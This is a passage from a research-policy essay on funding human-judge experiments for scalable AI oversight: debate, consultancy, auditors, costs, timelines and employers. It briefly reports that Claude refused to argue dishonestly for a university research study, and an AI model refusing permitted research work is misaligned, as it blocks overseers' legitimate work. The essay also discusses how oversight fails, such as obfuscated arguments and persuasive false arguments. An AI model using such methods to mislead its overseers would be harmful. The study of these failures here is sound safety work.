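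A more radical objection is that human judgment cannot be made good enough to oversee AI far beyond human ability, whatever experimenters learn about it. Irving and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), debated scalable oversight for 90 minutes at the ILIAD III conference in August 2026. The forum user gustaf (2026) published a written version, *Transcript*. Yudkowsky began by calling superalignment, the problem of aligning AI much more capable than people, "kind of beyond the reach of current human institutions or their close neighbors". Irving held up a hand to signal strong disagreement.

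Yudkowsky had helped to write *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), a longer statement of the pessimistic view. It predicts human extinction if researchers build superintelligence with anything like current methods. It argues that AI won't stop at human ability and may pass it quickly. In the board game Go, AI went within a year from never beating a professional to never losing to one. If general ability improved as quickly, a judge who could follow an AI's arguments might be no use a year later.

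Irving also doubts current methods. He told 80,000 Hours that "none of the methods people are applying definitely work at scale", and that AI development should already have slowed down. But he thinks some of the many possible oversight methods would work, and worries that companies will pick the wrong ones. So he and Yudkowsky seem to disagree less about the methods in use than about whether anyone can find better ones soon enough.

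Irving's examples support both sides. A Go program that trains only against a weak opponent of fixed strength learns tricks that beat that opponent but loses badly to a strong one. A human judge is also an opponent of more or less fixed strength. His more hopeful example is Robert Moses, a New York official who drafted bills with hidden clauses that gave him power. Legislators noticed the clauses only after passing the bills. Irving thinks the trick would have failed if a rival as skilled as Moses had pointed the clauses out.

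Debate relies on flaws being easier to recognise than to find. It fails when people can't recognise a flaw even after someone points it out, or when the rival debater can't find it, as with obfuscated arguments. Nobody knows how often superhuman systems would produce flaws of either kind.

If Yudkowsky is right, encouraging results from judge experiments are worth little, because they come from systems that people can still roughly follow. They could do harm if a company used them to justify going ahead. Results showing that oversight fails would be more useful, since they would support the aggressive policy response that Bensinger and colleagues want, although a funder who shares their view might do better to spend the money on policy directly. If Irving is right, experiments can help show which oversight methods work. On either view, money is better spent on a study in which researchers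 try hard to make oversight fail than on another demonstration that it helps on average.

There is also a less demanding role for human judges. In *Paul Christiano*, Patel (2026) reports that Christiano, one of the inventors of debate, expects better graders to help only for the next few generations of models. After that, the hope is that AI systems will work out how to control their successors. People would then have to decide whether to believe the AI systems' solution, which might be only slightly beyond work they could do themselves.

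### Whether there is enough time

Forecasters disagree about how long that period will last. Christiano, who recently joined OpenAI's board, gives a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow a government will exist within a year. In another interview, *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo put the chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 above 50%. Ege Erdil put it at around 20%, with 2040 as his median date for full automation. Irving's most likely case is two to three years.

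These periods are short for academic research, where a team may apply for a grant in one year, hire in the next and publish in the third. But on Christiano's figure, a year-long study still has about a two-in-three chance of finishing first, and many of these studies could take less time. Liu and colleagues needed about 15 minutes from each participant, and even Recchia's freelancers, who researched 48 questions each, finished in several weeks. Short timelines are therefore a stronger argument against slow funding than against running the experiments.

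AI agents may also overtake human researchers. Two Anthropic researchers spent seven days on a problem closely related to oversight, training a strong model with a weaker one as its teacher. They recovered 23% of the performance that the strong model loses by learning from a weak teacher. A group of AI agents then recovered 97% in five more days, working a combined 800 hours at a cost of about $18,000. Funders could fairly ask why they should pay for months of work with human participants when agents improve this quickly.

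However, the agents had a score to improve. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner chose ten well-known faults that public benchmarks already measure, such as deception and flattery, and gave them to agents to fix. The agents' best methods beat the ideas of experienced researchers, though the comparison was somewhat unfair because the human researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas. Chen and colleagues contrast these faults with hard-to-supervise problems, including scalable oversight itself, where flawed human judgment may let an AI researcher's errors through. Agents can speed up an experiment on judges by writing the software and analysing the data, but they can't supply the human verdicts.

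Results may also become outdated. GPT-4 was bad at defending wrong answers in 2023, but that may not be true of the models of late 2026. People change too, as they get used to AI and learn when to distrust it, so Irving and Askell's remark that humans will not change was too strong.

Accuracy figures probably go out of date quickly, but the failures that experiments find can last much longer. OpenAI's human debates had exposed the problem of obfuscated arguments by 2020, and Irving still says it has no good solution. A team can also reuse its software, its trained judges and its questions with checked answers, so repeating an experiment on each new model costs little more than the participants' pay. Funders could make these repeats a condition of a grant.

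### What AI companies may already know

The last premise is that the work won't happen otherwise. AI companies buy large amounts of human feedback, and the teams who manage it must learn which raters are careless, which instructions are confusing and when specialists disagree. These teams may know more about human judges than anyone could learn from all the published experiments, but they publish little of it, so outsiders can't tell whether they do.

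This knowledge may not cover the important cases. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Irving argued that companies notice mistakes that make a model less capable, because a weak model is no use to them, but may not notice mistakes in alignment until it is too late. The same should apply to raters' errors. A company finds out that raters approved broken code when customers complain, but it may hear no complaint about a wrong answer that nobody can check. To find such mistakes, a team would have to plant errors or withhold known answers from raters, and it has little reason to do this during ordinary data collection.

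Another version of the objection is that the field has grown without much help. Most of the people in published experiments took part in studies from 2026, and several of those studies had modest budgets. Liu and colleagues paid their participants at most $2,000 in total. But small budgets also seem to have shaped what researchers studied. They have mostly run short tests on volunteers recruited online. Studies with specialists, or with debaters trained against people, are missing and cost far more. These expensive experiments do seem to need more money, but it is doubtful that the cheap ones do.

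### What an informative study costs

The number of people an experiment needs depends mainly on the size of the effect it is meant to detect. For two groups of equal size, each person giving one verdict, the usual approximation is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where n is the number of people in each group, and p₁ and p₂ are the two groups' true accuracy. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% when the groups don't really differ. The 0.84 gives the experiment 80% power, meaning that it detects a real difference of the stated size four times out of five.

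| Accuracy without and with help | People per group | Pay at $5 each | Pay at $150 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 60% | about 385 | about $4,000 | about $116,000 |
| 55% and 60% | about 1,530 | about $15,000 | about $459,000 |

Halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of people needed. The $5 column uses what Liu and colleagues paid, $4.50 for about 15 minutes plus $0.50 for a correct verdict, and leaves out recruitment fees.

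Many published experiments were too small by this standard. Carro's main comparison had 92 people in one group and 80 in the other, which gave it only about a one-in-four chance of detecting a ten-point difference between debate and consultancy. Liu and colleagues had enough people to show an effect for their four rhetorical tricks pooled together, but not for any one of them. Anchoring, for example, moved verdicts by an estimated 9.2 points, with a confidence interval from −2.4 to 20.4.

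Testing whether people catch an AI's errors takes still more verdicts, because only the cases where the AI is wrong count. Suppose a critic raises the share of errors people catch from 50% to 60%. Detecting that increase takes about 385 wrong answers in each group. If the AI is right 90% of the time, each group needs about 3,850 verdicts, and the two groups together cost $38,500 at $5 per verdict. Adding errors would be cheaper, but participants might notice that the AI was often wrong and trust it less than they would in practice.

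These sums are still small for AI research, but the amount of expert time is not. Chen and colleagues paid their human researchers $150 an hour for up to eight hours. The right-hand column of the table assumes one hour per verdict at that rate. If each verdict took eight hours, even the smaller study would cost $924,000 and need 770 specialists, which is more than some fields have.

Researchers can instead ask each specialist for many verdicts. Forty specialists who judge 20 one-hour debates each would produce 800 verdicts for $120,000. These would tell the researchers less than 800 verdicts from different people, because one person's verdicts tend to resemble each other. If the correlation between them were 0.05, an invented but plausible value, the 800 verdicts would be worth about

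800 / (1 + 19 × 0.05) ≈ 410

independent ones. Having every specialist judge under both methods would recover some of the loss. The questions need to be numerous too. Liu and colleagues drew all 68 of their debates from four detective stories, and recruiting more readers for the same four stories would say little about a fifth.

Salaries usually cost more than payments to participants. Two researchers and an engineer might cost an employer $600,000 a year, 40 times the participant payments for the larger online study. They have to write questions, get specialists to check the answers, build the software, and train people or models to argue well for the wrong side. With another $400,000 a year for expert judges, the team would cost about $1 million a year. Four such teams could run for three years on $12 million, less than a tenth of Coefficient Giving's grant to Resolution. That would be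 a large expansion for this subject, though it would fund only about a dozen posts.

### Who should employ the researchers

The comparison below is a rough generalisation, and individual employers differ.

| Employer | Access to unreleased models | Independence | Speed | Freedom to publish null results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI company | Direct | Weak, because the employer sells the system | Fast if managers want the result | Managers decide |
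| Government institute | By agreement with companies | Independent of companies, but not of ministers | Variable | Good, apart from security and confidentiality limits |
| University | Rare | Strong | Often slow | Strong, though journals tend to prefer positive results |
| Nonprofit | By agreement, if at all | Depends on its funders | Fast once it has money | Strong if its funders accept failures |

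Irving argues that safety researchers at AI companies should, on the margin, move to governments or nonprofits. The companies already have many such researchers, so one more adds less there. Government researchers are also closer to policymakers, and Irving found that other governments listened more readily to research from AISI than to similar work from independent groups. Irving has an interest in this advice, since Resolution, a nonprofit, is hiring, but the point about diminishing returns seems sound for a field this small.

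Government work need not be slow. Irving thought AISI was less bureaucratic than DeepMind when he joined, though it became more bureaucratic as it grew. He said AISI hires talented junior people much more easily than senior ones. This matters a lot for judge experiments, because bad design can make the data from every participant useless, so a few senior posts may be worth more than several junior ones.

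Studying debaters that have learned to win against people requires a capable model, the freedom to train it, and permission for it to lie in the experiment. Companies have all three, and other employers will struggle to get them. The New York University group had to rewrite its instructions because Claude refused to argue dishonestly. It would be sensible for the company to supply the model and for an outside team to design the study, register its analysis in advance and keep the right to publish.

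That right matters because many of the most useful results will be disappointing. Recchia's null results and New York University's account of its abandoned code debates both came from outside the large companies. Complexity theorists count three known barriers to resolving the P versus NP problem among their field's famous results, and Irving wants alignment researchers to value obstacles in the same way. A funder can encourage this by paying for the experiment whatever the result.

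The core of the work suits an experimental psychologist or cognitive scientist who can program, knows how language models are trained, and has designed large studies with repeated measurements. "Social scientist" is too broad a label for the people these teams need, because it also covers anthropologists, political scientists and many economists who have never run an experiment on human judgment.

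Other skills matter for particular experiments. Economists who study incentives can design payments that reward honest confidence. Researchers who study how people watch for rare events would be useful for auditing, where nearly everything a judge reviews is harmless. Debate experiments need people who can argue convincingly for a falsehood, and every specialist subject needs someone to check the answer key. Few people have all these skills, so funding a small team makes more sense than searching for one person who does.

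### What to fund first

The best study to fund first is probably one of human auditors. Specialists would review AI-written code or research, some of it containing errors that had survived training against an AI judge, and researchers would measure how many errors they caught and how often they objected to sound work. Companies could use auditors with current models, so the results would matter even if advanced AI arrives very soon. Forty specialists and the budget above would be enough for a useful start.

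The next study should search for false arguments that persuade people. A team could generate 200 of them, have an AI opponent reply to each, and show each exchange to 20 people online. Paying for the 4,000 verdicts would cost about $20,000. The team would then try the most successful arguments on new judges. This is a weaker test than training a debater on human verdicts, but a university or nonprofit could run it without a company's help and learn whether the more expensive test is worth doing.

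Open consultancy also needs a proper test against an AI critic, with human judges and a current model that chooses its own answers. The same project could include a planned test of Recchia's exploratory finding that people who had read arguments for both answers did better when the AI was wrong.

AISI's agenda lists several more candidates, including human trials of prover–estimator debate and cross-examination, and tests of whether small changes to an oversight method's inputs drastically change its output. Cross-examination should be easier to test now than with human debaters, because experimenters can restart a language model from any point in the transcript. Tests of small changes cost even less, since a team can add them to almost any other experiment.

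Studies of selection, training and transfer deserve money if they follow the same judges over dozens of verdicts. They are slower, so a funder who expects superintelligence within two years might reasonably postpone them.

Funders should be more reluctant to pay for another experiment that compares untrained AI debaters, arguing over two answers to a factual question, with a consultant assigned one answer. Several teams have already shown that people's accuracy usually rises after such debates. Another small study that pools several rhetorical tricks would add little to Liu's, although one large enough to measure each trick separately might help train judges. Many groups can already afford experiments that use only AI judges.
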